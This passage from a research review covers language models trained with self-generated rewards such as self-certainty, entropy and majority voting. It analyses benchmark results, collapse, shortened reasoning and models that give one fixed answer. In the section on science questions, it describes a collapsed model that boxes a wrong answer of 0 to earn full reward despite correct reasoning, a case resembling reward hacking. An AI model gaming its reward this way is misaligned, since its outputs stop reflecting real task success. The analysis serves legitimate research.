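With little or no penalty, the gain on LiveCodeBench disappeared and the MMLU-Pro score fell about two points below its starting level, but the MATH500 score barely changed. The losses are small and the results come from single runs, but they suggest that a model can get worse in held-out domains without a clear drop in its mathematics scores.

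Fifty steps of self-certainty training on programming problems also raised the 3B model's MATH500 score from 54.4% to 57.2%.

### Instruction following and general questions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of rewards in *Co-rewarding* and proposed three variants of majority voting meant to prevent collapse. Co-rewarding-I rewards answers that match the majority answer to a rephrased question. Co-rewarding-II takes the vote among answers from a copy of the model whose parameters are a slowly updated average of past ones, so the model being trained has less influence on its own reward. Co-rewarding-III combines the two.

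They trained several models on MATH and on DAPO-14k, the English part of the DAPO problems. They tested instruction following with IFEval, which has 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. The IFEval score here is the average of four accuracies, measured per prompt and per instruction, each with strict and loose matching.

IFEval scores, in percent:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO |
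|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Verified | 52.8 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 53.1 |
| Self-certainty | 51.0 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Negative entropy | 51.8 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Majority vote | 51.8 | 51.5 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 54.1 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 55.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 60.7 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 51.9 |
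| Co-rewarding-III | 53.7 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 49.9 |

MMLU-Pro scores, in percent:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9 | 52.9 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Verified | 57.1 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 34.3 | 33.8 |
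| Self-certainty | 54.2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Negative entropy | 54.9 | 54.6 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 60.0 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 57.5 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 52.8 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Co-rewarding-III | 59.1 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 34.5 | 34.0 |

Two of the IFEval figures are doubtful. The paper's summary tables give 50.89 as the 8B model's starting score, but the four accuracies behind it average 50.32. One component of the 60.7 for Co-rewarding-II is a prompt-level accuracy of 65.59%, but no whole number of prompts out of 541 gives that percentage.

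IFEval has 541 prompts, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Most of the changes in the Qwen models' IFEval scores under the three plain self-generated rewards were no larger than that, so these rewards had little visible effect on instruction following. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, got worse with every reward, including verified rewards, so its losses cannot be attributed to self-generated rewards alone. When it was trained on DAPO-14k, Co-rewarding-III caused the largest drop, but when it was trained on MATH, verified rewards lowered its score by nearly ten points, far more than self-certainty did.

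Results on the two instruction benchmarks can also conflict. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on MATH with verified rewards, its AlpacaEval score rose from 11.1% to 13.6%. The two groups used different training setups, and AlpacaEval measures whether a judge likes the response rather than whether it obeys explicit constraints.

MMLU-Pro scores rose in every column of the table, but the benchmark includes mathematics, physics and chemistry, so part of it is close to the training domain. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on DAPO-14k, self-certainty produced lower scores than verified rewards did, by 10 points in mathematics and 14 in chemistry, but by less than one in health and about two in law. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report scores by subject from before training, so readers can't tell how much of the overall gain came from calculation.

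Co-rewarding is reported to preserve general ability, but Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH was a clear exception. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.8% to 41.1% with verified rewards, to between 42.8% and 43.4% with the three plain self-generated rewards, and to 37.5% with Co-rewarding-II. MATH500 scores improved in all these runs. A loss on general questions can therefore occur without collapse, and even without a self-generated reward.

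### Format, attempts and visible reasoning

Part of the improvement comes from answering in the format the benchmark requires. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71% on the competition problems in MATH500 but only 26% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that were unlikely to be too hard for it. Majority-vote training on MATH raised its GSM8K score to 90% but its MATH500 score to only 77%, so most of the GSM8K gain probably came from producing answers that the grading program could recognize.

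*No Free Lunch*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that benchmark scores can rise because of better formatting. In 20 training steps, the number of MATH500 answers marked correct for Qwen2.5-3B rose by 28, although the model solved two fewer problems. The number of right answers in the wrong format fell from 31 to one.

Instruction-tuned models gained little from the same training and often got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their low initial entropy, meaning that these models are already fairly certain of each token. To test the idea, they built intermediate models by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

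$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained these models with self-certainty as the reward. But a larger share $r$ of the instruction-tuned model should both lower entropy and improve formatting, so the comparison can't easily separate the two explanations.

Format also affects code scores. On one LiveCodeBench problem that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, Qwen2.5-3B at first returned only the placeholder comment from the prompt. It did the same after 10 and 20 steps of self-certainty training, then wrote a wrong program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40. On another problem, the model trained on verified rewards returned only the placeholder, and on a third it refused to help. These are selected examples without counts, but they suggest that some of the difference between 15.3% and 8.5% comes from how often each model attempted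 the task. Low starting scores on larger models also suggest that format matters. Qwen2.5-7B began at 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, below the much smaller 3B model.

Zhao and colleagues tested MMLU-Pro with the benchmark's own prompts and the other benchmarks with the chat format from training, so MMLU-Pro gives a rough check on how much of the gain came from learning that format. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on self-certainty raised GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1% but MMLU-Pro only from 29.7% to 31.0%. Much of what the model learned was apparently how to respond to the chat format.

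Format is unlikely to explain all of the gain on CRUXEval-O. The benchmark's prompts require the reasoning and the answer to go inside a structured block. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with self-certainty often worked through the program in ordinary text before filling in the block, while models trained on verified rewards usually filled it in right away. Writing out the steps probably helps with tracing a program, so a habit learned on mathematics may have raised accuracy on code.

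This is the opposite of truncated reasoning, but it shows that a change in style can transfer from one domain to another. Accuracy alone doesn't show this change, or that the model no longer follows the instruction to put its reasoning inside the block. A shift toward shorter reasoning could also go unnoticed on a benchmark where short answers are good enough.

Sharpening may also contribute, as it did in the six-problem experiment by He and colleagues. It could raise scores on code or general questions when the model's most likely answer is usually correct.

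### Why majority votes resemble verified rewards

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on MATH, majority votes seem to have had similar side effects to verified rewards. The model's IFEval score fell 9.8 points with verified rewards and 9.4 with majority votes, but only about 2.5 with either certainty reward. Its CRUXEval-O score rose from 25.4% to 31.9% with verified rewards and to 31.3% with majority votes, but changed by no more than a point with either certainty reward.

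The analysis by Wilson and colleagues offers a possible reason, because it implies that the two rewards push the parameters in nearly the same direction even when many votes are wrong. The simplest case is one where chance flips each verified reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected value of the new reward $\tilde r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

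The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update keeps its direction and its length scales by $1-2\varepsilon$, so flipping 30% of the rewards reduces it to 40% of its original length.

Real voting errors might not be independent, so Wilson and colleagues measured the updates directly. They split the problems into two halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the verified update from the other. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was 0.360. The cosine between verified updates from different halves was only 0.371. Both values are low because most of each prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. To correct for this, they divided the first cosine by the geometric mean of the cosine between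 two verified updates and the cosine between two majority-vote updates, which gave 0.997 (95% interval 0.921 to 1.072).

On Qwen3-4B-Base, most of the help for a wrongly labeled problem came from the other problems in its batch. They contributed 0.075 to the cosine between the whole update and the direction that verified rewards would favor for that problem, while the problem's own wrong label contributed 0.007. During training, the majority answer on new problems changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as it would from resampling alone.

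Verified training still finished with higher majority accuracy on new problems, so the two runs did diverge despite the agreement between their updates. The measurements also come from mathematics, and extending them to instruction following is an inference from the benchmark scores. Another possible explanation for those scores is that the certainty-reward runs changed Llama less simply because the tested models had trained for fewer steps.

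### Random rewards as a control

When $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the formula for flipped rewards, the reward is random and unrelated to correctness, so the expected update is zero. Random and other spurious rewards can still improve some base models on mathematics, presumably through chance or parts of the algorithm that the formula omits, such as clipping. If a random reward also raised code scores, we could learn little about self-certainty from a similar rise after self-certainty training.

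Zhao and colleagues tried a coin-toss reward on Qwen2.5-3B while training on MATH, and the model's performance deteriorated severely. So not just any reward would have produced this model's gains with self-certainty. But they tried this control on only one of their models and did not report its effect on code or instruction following. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not compare against a random reward. A reward for correct formatting alone would be an even more useful control, because it would show how much of the held-out gain requires more than a formatting reward.

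### The choice of checkpoint

When a run improves and then collapses, its published score depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) the researchers test. In the *No Free Lunch* run, almost all of the gain at step 20 was gone by step 40.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues evidently tested the models trained with their plain self-generated rewards before collapse. A separate table lists scores for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO-14k before and after collapse, and the "before" scores match the main results on all seven benchmarks that the two tables share. They describe the training and evaluation without giving the step number or a rule for choosing it. The other models' scores must also come from before collapse, because their mathematics scores are near or above the starting level, whereas collapse brought mathematics scores close to zero.

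The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison between rewards. Self-certainty and negative entropy collapsed quickly in all of these experiments, while majority voting sometimes lasted longer and verified training stayed stable. A table of pre-collapse checkpoints can therefore compare models with very different amounts of training. A small drop in IFEval score may mean that the reward is harmless or that the run had to stop early.

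Scores in different domains can also peak at different times. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, LiveCodeBench scores kept rising after MATH500 scores had leveled off. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with self-certainty on DAPO-14k, its MATH500 score had already fallen from 71.2% to 68.4%, but its LiveCodeBench score had risen from 11.0% to 25.9%. Choosing a checkpoint by its mathematics score can therefore miss later gains and losses in other domains.

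Researchers also need outside information to stop training at the right moment, because they cannot predict collapse from the self-generated reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues monitored their runs on 5,000 problems with known answers. If researchers use such a set to decide when to stop, the known answers have helped produce the resulting model, even though they were not part of its reward.

Researchers can select settings the same way they select checkpoints. With Zhao and colleagues' original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and this behavior became stronger with training. They simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and drew more samples per problem, and the published 7B and 14B scores come from these revised runs. Their planned single pass on the 3B model left less room for such selection, although even there GSM8K accuracy was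 slightly lower at step 58 (79.2%) than at step 10 (81.1%). With verified rewards, it rose from 75.8% to 82.6% over the same period.

All the IFEval and AlpacaEval instruction-following results in these papers come from models that had not collapsed. The general question-answering scores given here also predate collapse, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues included collapsed models in a separate comparison on MMLU-Pro and code.

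## Training runs followed past collapse and tested on another domain

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of carry-over so far. They trained a model on code with certainty rewards, continued long after its accuracy had begun to fall, and tested it on competition mathematics during training. Its mathematics scores fell too. However, they did not report the length of its mathematics responses, so we can only infer that truncated reasoning carried over.

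### Training on code

Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems from programming competitions. Each step used 64 problems with 16 samples per problem, with no KL penalty and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. One pass through the problems takes about 105 steps, and many of their comparisons stop there.

Each of four runs used a different certainty reward, and a control run used verified rewards from program tests. Three of the certainty rewards were self-certainty, token entropy and the length-normalized log probability. The fourth, probability disparity, is the average gap between the two most likely tokens at each position:

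$$r_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\bigr)$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest token probabilities.

All four are averages over tokens, so unlike sequence probability, none of them directly penalizes length. Even so, by step 100 the responses had shrunk to between a tenth and a seventh of their original length, and the density of reasoning words had fallen by more than half. The control run changed much less.

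A reward that averages log probability over tokens can favor short responses if the model drops the uncertain part. Suppose a response has 6,000 tokens of exploration with an average log probability of −0.3, followed by 1,000 tokens of final solution with an average of −0.1. The average for the whole response is −0.27, and leaving out the exploration raises the reward to −0.1.

Early in training, the certainty rewards worked about as well as verified ones. Token entropy raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 to 16.6% at step 30, while the control run reached 15.4% at step 100. Self-certainty raised accuracy to a peak of about 15% but then harmed it the most, lowering it to 9.3% by step 200.

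Some runs ended in long responses rather than short ones. In the default setup with 16 samples per problem, runs with the three rewards other than self-certainty ended at steps 150 to 170 with responses close to the 8,192-token limit and almost no uncertainty about any token. With eight or 12 samples, runs with the same rewards ended in short responses. The long responses resemble the repetition that He and colleagues saw under entropy rewards on mathematics. Jin and colleagues do not explain how runs with the same settings could have short responses at step 100 and maximum-length ones 50 steps later. Accuracy with long responses was 13% to 14%, no worse than in most cases with short responses, so neither length nor accuracy alone is enough to identify the behavior.

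### The drop in mathematics scores

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 32 samples per problem. Under probability disparity, pass@32 dropped from 76.7% (23 problems) to 60.0% (18 problems) between steps 80 and 105. Over the same steps, the control run's average accuracy stayed at about 28% and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%.

One run's figure is pass@32, while the other's is majority-vote accuracy. The majority-vote figure is also surprisingly high for a model that is right 28% of the time, because the correct answer would have to be the most common one on 23 of 30 problems. That is possible if the wrong answers vary widely, but the figure may be a mislabeled pass@32.

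A difference of five problems is also small. If the model lost five problems and gained none, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. If it lost seven and gained two, the p-value is 0.18. Jin and colleagues report no repeat runs, and they chose this reward as their example from among four.

Pass@32 is most sensitive to problems the model rarely solves. If each sample has a probability $q$ of being correct, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^{32}$, which is 97% for $q = 0.1$, 48% for $q = 0.02$ and 15% for $q = 0.005$. We can therefore infer little from the drop about problems the model used to solve often. The drop could also come from samples becoming more alike, without any change in how long the model reasons.

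A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with a limit of 16,384 tokens and added a run with random rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over all samples, was 29.8% with verified rewards and 27.5% with random ones. All four certainty rewards did worse than random, so their lower mathematics scores aren't simply a result of training on code. On LiveCodeBench v5, random rewards gave 15.2% and the best certainty reward 14.5%. Random rewards are an imperfect control, though, because they push the parameters in no consistent direction and probably move them less than certainty rewards do.

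### Response length on mathematics problems

The best evidence that the mathematics responses became shorter comes from tests with different length limits. At step 80, raising the limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the control run's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.2% to 28.6%, presumably because some solutions needed the extra tokens. For the models trained on certainty rewards, this benefit disappeared at later checkpoints. Jin and colleagues attribute this to truncated outputs, since a higher limit does not help a model that stops after 1,000 tokens.

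Endless repetition would have the same effect. Responses to programming problems were short at step 100, so short mathematics responses are the more likely explanation for checkpoints around that step. For later checkpoints, the length limit is consistent with either explanation.

*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) includes the missing measurement, but for a different reward, which is modeled on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. After training, responses were 28% shorter on MATH500, which the paper counts as in-domain, and 31% shorter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A change in length can therefore transfer fully to a held-out domain. But accuracy stayed above the untrained model's on every benchmark, so this wasn't truncated reasoning in the sense used here.

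### Larger models

The same kind of training on code did little harm to Qwen3-4B. With self-certainty as the reward, the model scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% with verified rewards, and it kept its lead on code through step 105. In mathematics, it scored slightly lower than it did with verified rewards, with 62.9% compared with 64.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.1% compared with 52.5% on AIME 2025.

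Qwen3-4B's responses to programming problems also got shorter and used fewer reasoning words, although self-certainty and token entropy shortened them less than the other two rewards did. Qwen3-4B may have dropped unnecessary text, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model apparently dropped steps it needed.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model specialized in programming, shortened its responses about as badly as the smallest model did. However, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was below 10% with every reward, including verified ones, so a further loss would be hard to detect. The evidence of harm to mathematical performance therefore comes from one model, trained under two length limits.

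### Recovery with verified rewards

To test whether later training could undo the damage, Jin and colleagues trained checkpoints from the certainty-reward runs for 40 more steps with verified rewards. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, in percent. Training with verified rewards from the start gave 15.4%.

| Certainty reward used first | Continued from step 50 | Continued from step 105 |
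|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Length-normalized log probability | 14.3 | 13.9, then down to 12.9 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that verified rewards cannot repair the late checkpoints. The self-certainty result fits this conclusion, since continuing from step 80 gave 12.5%, 3.1 points less than continuing from the early checkpoint. But with token entropy and probability disparity, the late checkpoints finished within half a point of the early ones. LiveCodeBench v5 has 279 problems, so 3.1 points is about nine problems and 0.4 points is about one.

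The late token-entropy checkpoint used few reasoning words and had almost no uncertainty when its recovery began, yet its accuracy was still rising after 40 steps. Those steps covered at most 2,560 problems, so the training seems more likely to have restored the use of an existing ability than to have taught the model to program again. Jin and colleagues did not report mathematics scores for the recovered models, so it's unknown whether repairing the behavior on code also repairs it on mathematics.

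### Training on the test problems themselves

Jin and colleagues also trained the small model directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, without using the problems' tests. This is called test-time training because the model adapts to the questions it will be scored on. They describe three passes through the problems but report results up to step 136, which would be about 31 passes at 64 problems per step.

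Collapse came later than in the main experiment, with responses shortening sharply around step 70. Before that, the model trained on length-normalized log probability did well on mathematics, reaching a pass@32 of 80% on AIME 2024 at step 50, but its score then declined. Training on self-certainty lowered accuracy on the training problems from 16% to 10%, while training on token entropy kept it at about 14%. By step 136, a higher length limit no longer helped much with any of the rewards.

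The delay is consistent with the experiments of He and colleagues, in which small training sets were safer. But even training on a few hundred programming problems affected mathematics scores, which first rose and then fell.

### From mathematics to code and general questions

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 340 steps and compared self-certainty alone with a reward that combines self-certainty and answer agreement. A response's agreement score is the share of samples that have the same answer. They normalized the two parts separately before adding them, because otherwise self-certainty dominates the update. Another version of the combined reward also penalizes the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy.

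They tested code at step 160 only. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and reward at step 160 | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench v6 | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, verified | 74.9 | 55.2 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 22.4 | 22.6 | 24.5 | 0.8 | 12.6 |
| 1.5B, combined | 69.5 | 46.0 | 27.7 | 3.3 | 21.8 |
| 1.5B, combined with penalty | 68.3 | 51.6 | 29.9 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
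| 3B, verified | 84.9 | 64.4 | 40.3 | 6.4 | 41.0 |
| 3B, self-certainty | 73.3 | 55.0 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 36.1 |
| 3B, combined | 82.8 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 4.4 | 41.0 |
| 3B, combined with penalty | 80.7 | 62.4 | 39.0 | 7.7 | 38.3 |

Joarder and colleagues describe step 160 as a point before the late collapse, which is true of the 3B model but not of the 1.5B model trained on self-certainty. The 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy peaked at 72.9% at step 40, was falling steeply by step 160, and reached zero by step 200, so the code result in the 1.5B row was measured during the collapse.

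At that point, the self-certainty model's CRUXEval-O score was about half that of the model trained on verified rewards. Its GSM8K score was less than a third of that model's, and its MMLU-Pro score was more than three quarters. The harm reached code but was greatest in mathematics. There are no code scores from before training or from the peak, so we can't tell how much of the code gap came from lost ability and how much from a failure to improve. The LiveCodeBench scores are uninformative because all the 1.5B models scored below 4%.

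The two code responses they reproduce from this checkpoint don't look truncated. In one, the model traced a short Python function step by step and gave the number 1 where the correct output was a list containing 1. In the other, it wrote a plan to delete the text between two markers, then a program that kept only the text before the first marker. Both responses are selected examples, and nobody has reported code responses from after step 200.

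By step 240, the same model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems had shrunk to a template in which the model announced a systematic approach, named the first step twice and stopped without giving an answer. Responses averaged 282 characters.

Joarder and colleagues tested their models on MMLU-Pro through the end of training. These are the study's only held-out benchmark scores from fully collapsed models. The 1.5B model fell from a peak of 31.0% to 3.2%. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The lower score suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, as on the mathematics problems. MMLU-Pro used a different prompt, with five worked examples, so this failure was not tied to the exact format of the training prompts.

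At step 340, the 3B model scored zero on GSM8K and 0.8% on MATH500, but it still scored 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, down from 39.3%. Joarder and colleagues attribute the remaining MMLU-Pro score to the test's fixed list of options, which leaves less room for a degenerate answer. The worked examples may also have helped by showing the model how to proceed. Each model had only one run, so the difference between 3.2% and 28.0% may not be due to model size.

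Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed the same pattern in milder form. After 200 steps of self-certainty training, its MATH500 accuracy had fallen from a peak of 62.6% to 51.0%, slightly below the 52.8% measured before training. Its MMLU-Pro score was then 38.8%, two points higher than before training.

### From mathematics to science

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared final and best checkpoints on a broader set of subjects. Their method, SIF, sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages the certainty in each of ten windows. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible samples for that prompt. The update excludes responses under 550 tokens.

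They trained three models on MATH for 115 steps and tested them on eight mathematics and four science benchmarks. On Qwen3-1.7B, average scores were lower at the final checkpoint than at the best one, by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.7 in science. On the other two models, science scores fell by half a point or less. These differences are too small to show that degenerate behavior transferred. SIF is also designed to avoid collapse.

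Training with plain self-certainty collapsed in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80. But they took its science scores from the best checkpoint, so they never tested the collapsed model on science. They also report that scores on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, fell from 22.7% at a middle checkpoint of self-certainty training to 20.7% at a final one. In that experiment, the model trained on the benchmark's own questions, so the decline doesn't show transfer.

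Their example of a collapsed response is 3,641 tokens long, compared with 2,691 for the one before collapse. Asked for the divisors of 284, the model computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 out of its list, and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. In a separate comparison, where self-certainty did less damage, leaving short responses out of the updates raised final accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%, so truncated reasoning was apparently not the main problem for this model.

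### Lost ability or a transferred habit

A lower score on a held-out domain has at least two possible causes. The model may still stop early there, and so fail problems it could solve with a longer response. Or training may have damaged the parameters so much that the model could not solve those problems at any length. In the second case, the score could fall even if the trained behavior did not transfer.

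Joarder and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to solve mathematics problems. From step 100 of self-certainty training, it scored zero on mathematics with greedy decoding. From step 120, it also produced no correct answers when they drew eight samples for each GSM8K problem and 16 for each MATH500 problem. They reason that some samples should still have been correct if training had only made a bad response the most likely one.

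That argument would work for a mild preference but not for an extreme one. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so they drew about 10,500 samples. None was correct, which puts the average success rate below roughly 0.03%. A model that begins nearly every response with the same empty template would also have a success rate that low, even if it could solve the problems when it began differently.

Other results are hard to explain by a general loss of ability. The collapsed 3B model answered 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly while failing at grade-school arithmetic problems. Two of the four heavily collapsed code models almost fully recovered within 40 steps. However, the checkpoint from step 105 of self-certainty training did not recover, and the model that lost track of a divisor made its mistake during a long solution. Both causes may contribute, in proportions that depend on the reward and the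 model.

The two explanations for the drop on AIME predict different results when responses are equally long. If the model has a habit of stopping early, it should do much better when forced to continue, for example by blocking the token that ends a response or supplying the opening of a long solution written by the original model. If it has lost the ability to solve the problems, the extra length should make little difference. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Joarder and colleagues report such a test.

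## Measures of answer variety

A model's answers can become more uniform among its samples for one problem or across different problems. Uniformity within one problem may be harmless, since a model that knows an answer should give it every time, but a model that gives the same answer to different problems gets almost every problem wrong. Uniformity within a problem has carried over from mathematics to science questions, though in a weaker form. The clearest examples of uniformity across problems all come from the domain that the model trained on.

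### Two kinds of uniformity

Both kinds reduce the number of distinct answers in a batch, so a simple count can't always separate them. Entropy can. Let $X$ be a problem drawn at random from a test set and $A$ the model's final answer to it. Then

$$H(A) = H(A \mid X) + I(A;X)$$

The entropy of all the answers pooled together, $H(A)$, is the sum of two terms. The first, $H(A \mid X)$, is the average entropy of the answers to a single problem. The second, the mutual information $I(A;X)$, measures how much the answer depends on the problem. $H(A \mid X)$ falls when samples for the same problem agree, and $I(A;X)$ falls when the model gives the same answer to different problems.

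For example, a model might split its samples for each of four problems evenly between two answers that it gives to no other problem. The table shows the model's entropies in bits at this stage and at two later stages.

| Stage | $H(A)$ | $H(A \mid X)$ | $I(A;X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers to each problem | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One answer to each problem, all different | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same answer to every problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

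The model in the second row could answer every problem correctly, while the model in the third row gives the same answer to every problem and can be right only where that answer is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues saw both outcomes with the same reward. When they trained and tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model ended up repeating a single response to each problem in nearly every case. Its accuracy stayed high, so the answers must have differed between problems. When they trained on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems, the model eventually gave the same answer to every problem. They attribute the difference to the size of the training set, which also separated stable runs from collapsing ones in He and colleagues' experiments.

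### A model that always answers 1

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model's answer to every problem was 1. Shafayat and colleagues include a problem that involves counting the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. Before training, the model began a sensible derivation, but after collapse it wrote only the word "espionage" and a boxed 1. On another problem, an alternating sum of cubes, the model answered 4046 before training and 1 after collapse, again surrounded by unrelated words. This second example shows that the answer no longer depends on the problem. It doesn't show that the model lost the ability to solve it, because the answer before training was also wrong (the sum is 3159).

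Accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC peaked at nearly the same step and then fell. The study covers only competition mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the model would also answer 1 to a physics question, or what it would write if asked for a program.

Two variations prevented the collapse. In the first, Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained on the resulting fixed labels. Training probably stayed stable because a model that always answers 1 would be rewarded only on problems labeled 1.

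In the second, they trained on the third of the DAPO problems that were easiest for the model. The share of samples matching the majority answer soon settled at about 0.9, and accuracy held up through three passes. So strong agreement within each problem isn't a sign that the model is about to give the same answer to every problem. It may even protect against this, as the theory of a shared direction predicts.

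### Correct reasoning and a wrong final answer

In the DAPO run, the reasoning disappeared along with the correct answers. It remained in the sucrose and spinning-wheel examples from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which come from Qwen2.5-3B trained by majority vote on science questions. That model's accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps, or about 31 passes through the data (1,024 questions, 64 per step).

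At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 needs 68.4 grams of sucrose in 100 grams of water. It also correctly derived the maximum speed, $\tau_0/k$, of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance of $k\omega$, where $\omega$ is the wheel's speed. But every sample for both questions had 0 in the answer box, so each one earned the full reward of 1.0.

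A grading program that reads only the box would count both responses as failures, although the model could evidently still solve the problems. Only the boxed answer, which is the part the vote uses, was wrong. One would expect such a narrow change from a model that aims at the reward, but a simple bias toward writing 0 in the box would produce the same change.

If the damage is confined to the answer box, transfer would depend more on the format of the answer than on the subject. A new subject with the same kind of box could be badly affected, while a programming task without one might not be affected at all. The two examples don't test this, because both come from the training domain. They are also selected examples, and there is no count of how many of the collapsed model's wrong responses contain the right result.

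Such a count would be easy to make on any test set with known answers, by searching the reasoning for the correct value. As a more general test, the same study has a second language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supports the final answer, partly supports it, or doesn't support it. On a small sample, its labels agreed substantially with those of two other judge models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65). If a model trained on science began to contradict its own reasoning on mathematics problems, this test could detect it, whereas the drop in accuracy alone would look like a loss of ability.

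### Changes in the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues tracked the separation between answers and reasoning throughout training runs on mathematics by counting the distinct final answers in each batch. The count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer throughout a batch and then across batches.

An early fall in the number of distinct answers is ambiguous. A batch of 64 problems with eight samples each contains 512 answers. If the samples for each problem agree but the problems have different answers, the count drops to 64 harmlessly. Only a count well below the number of distinct correct answers shows that different problems are receiving the same answer. In these runs, the count fell to one.

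They also measured the KL divergence from the original model separately for the answer and for the reasoning. Under majority voting, the divergence rose sharply for the answer tokens and much more slowly for the reasoning tokens. The average over the whole response stayed low even when accuracy was close to zero, because the answer is a small part of the text. If three answer tokens in a 500-token response each have a divergence of 5, they add only 0.03 to the average.

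Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, saw the average divergence jump when their model collapsed, presumably because its entire response had turned into random tokens. A low average on a held-out domain therefore doesn't rule out a fixed answer there, so the answer tokens have to be measured separately.

Ye and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of blocking updates to the answer tokens from that of the softer reward they introduced alongside it. When they kept the new reward but restored the updates, the collapse returned. With updates at a quarter of their normal strength, training was about as stable as with none. At half strength, accuracy slowly declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. Updating the answer tokens directly therefore seems to be a main cause of the uniform answers, at least in mathematics.

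The evaluation also covered code, instruction following and general questions, but it used the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed late. Those scores therefore can't show how a model that always gives the same answer behaves on other tasks.

### From mathematics to science questions

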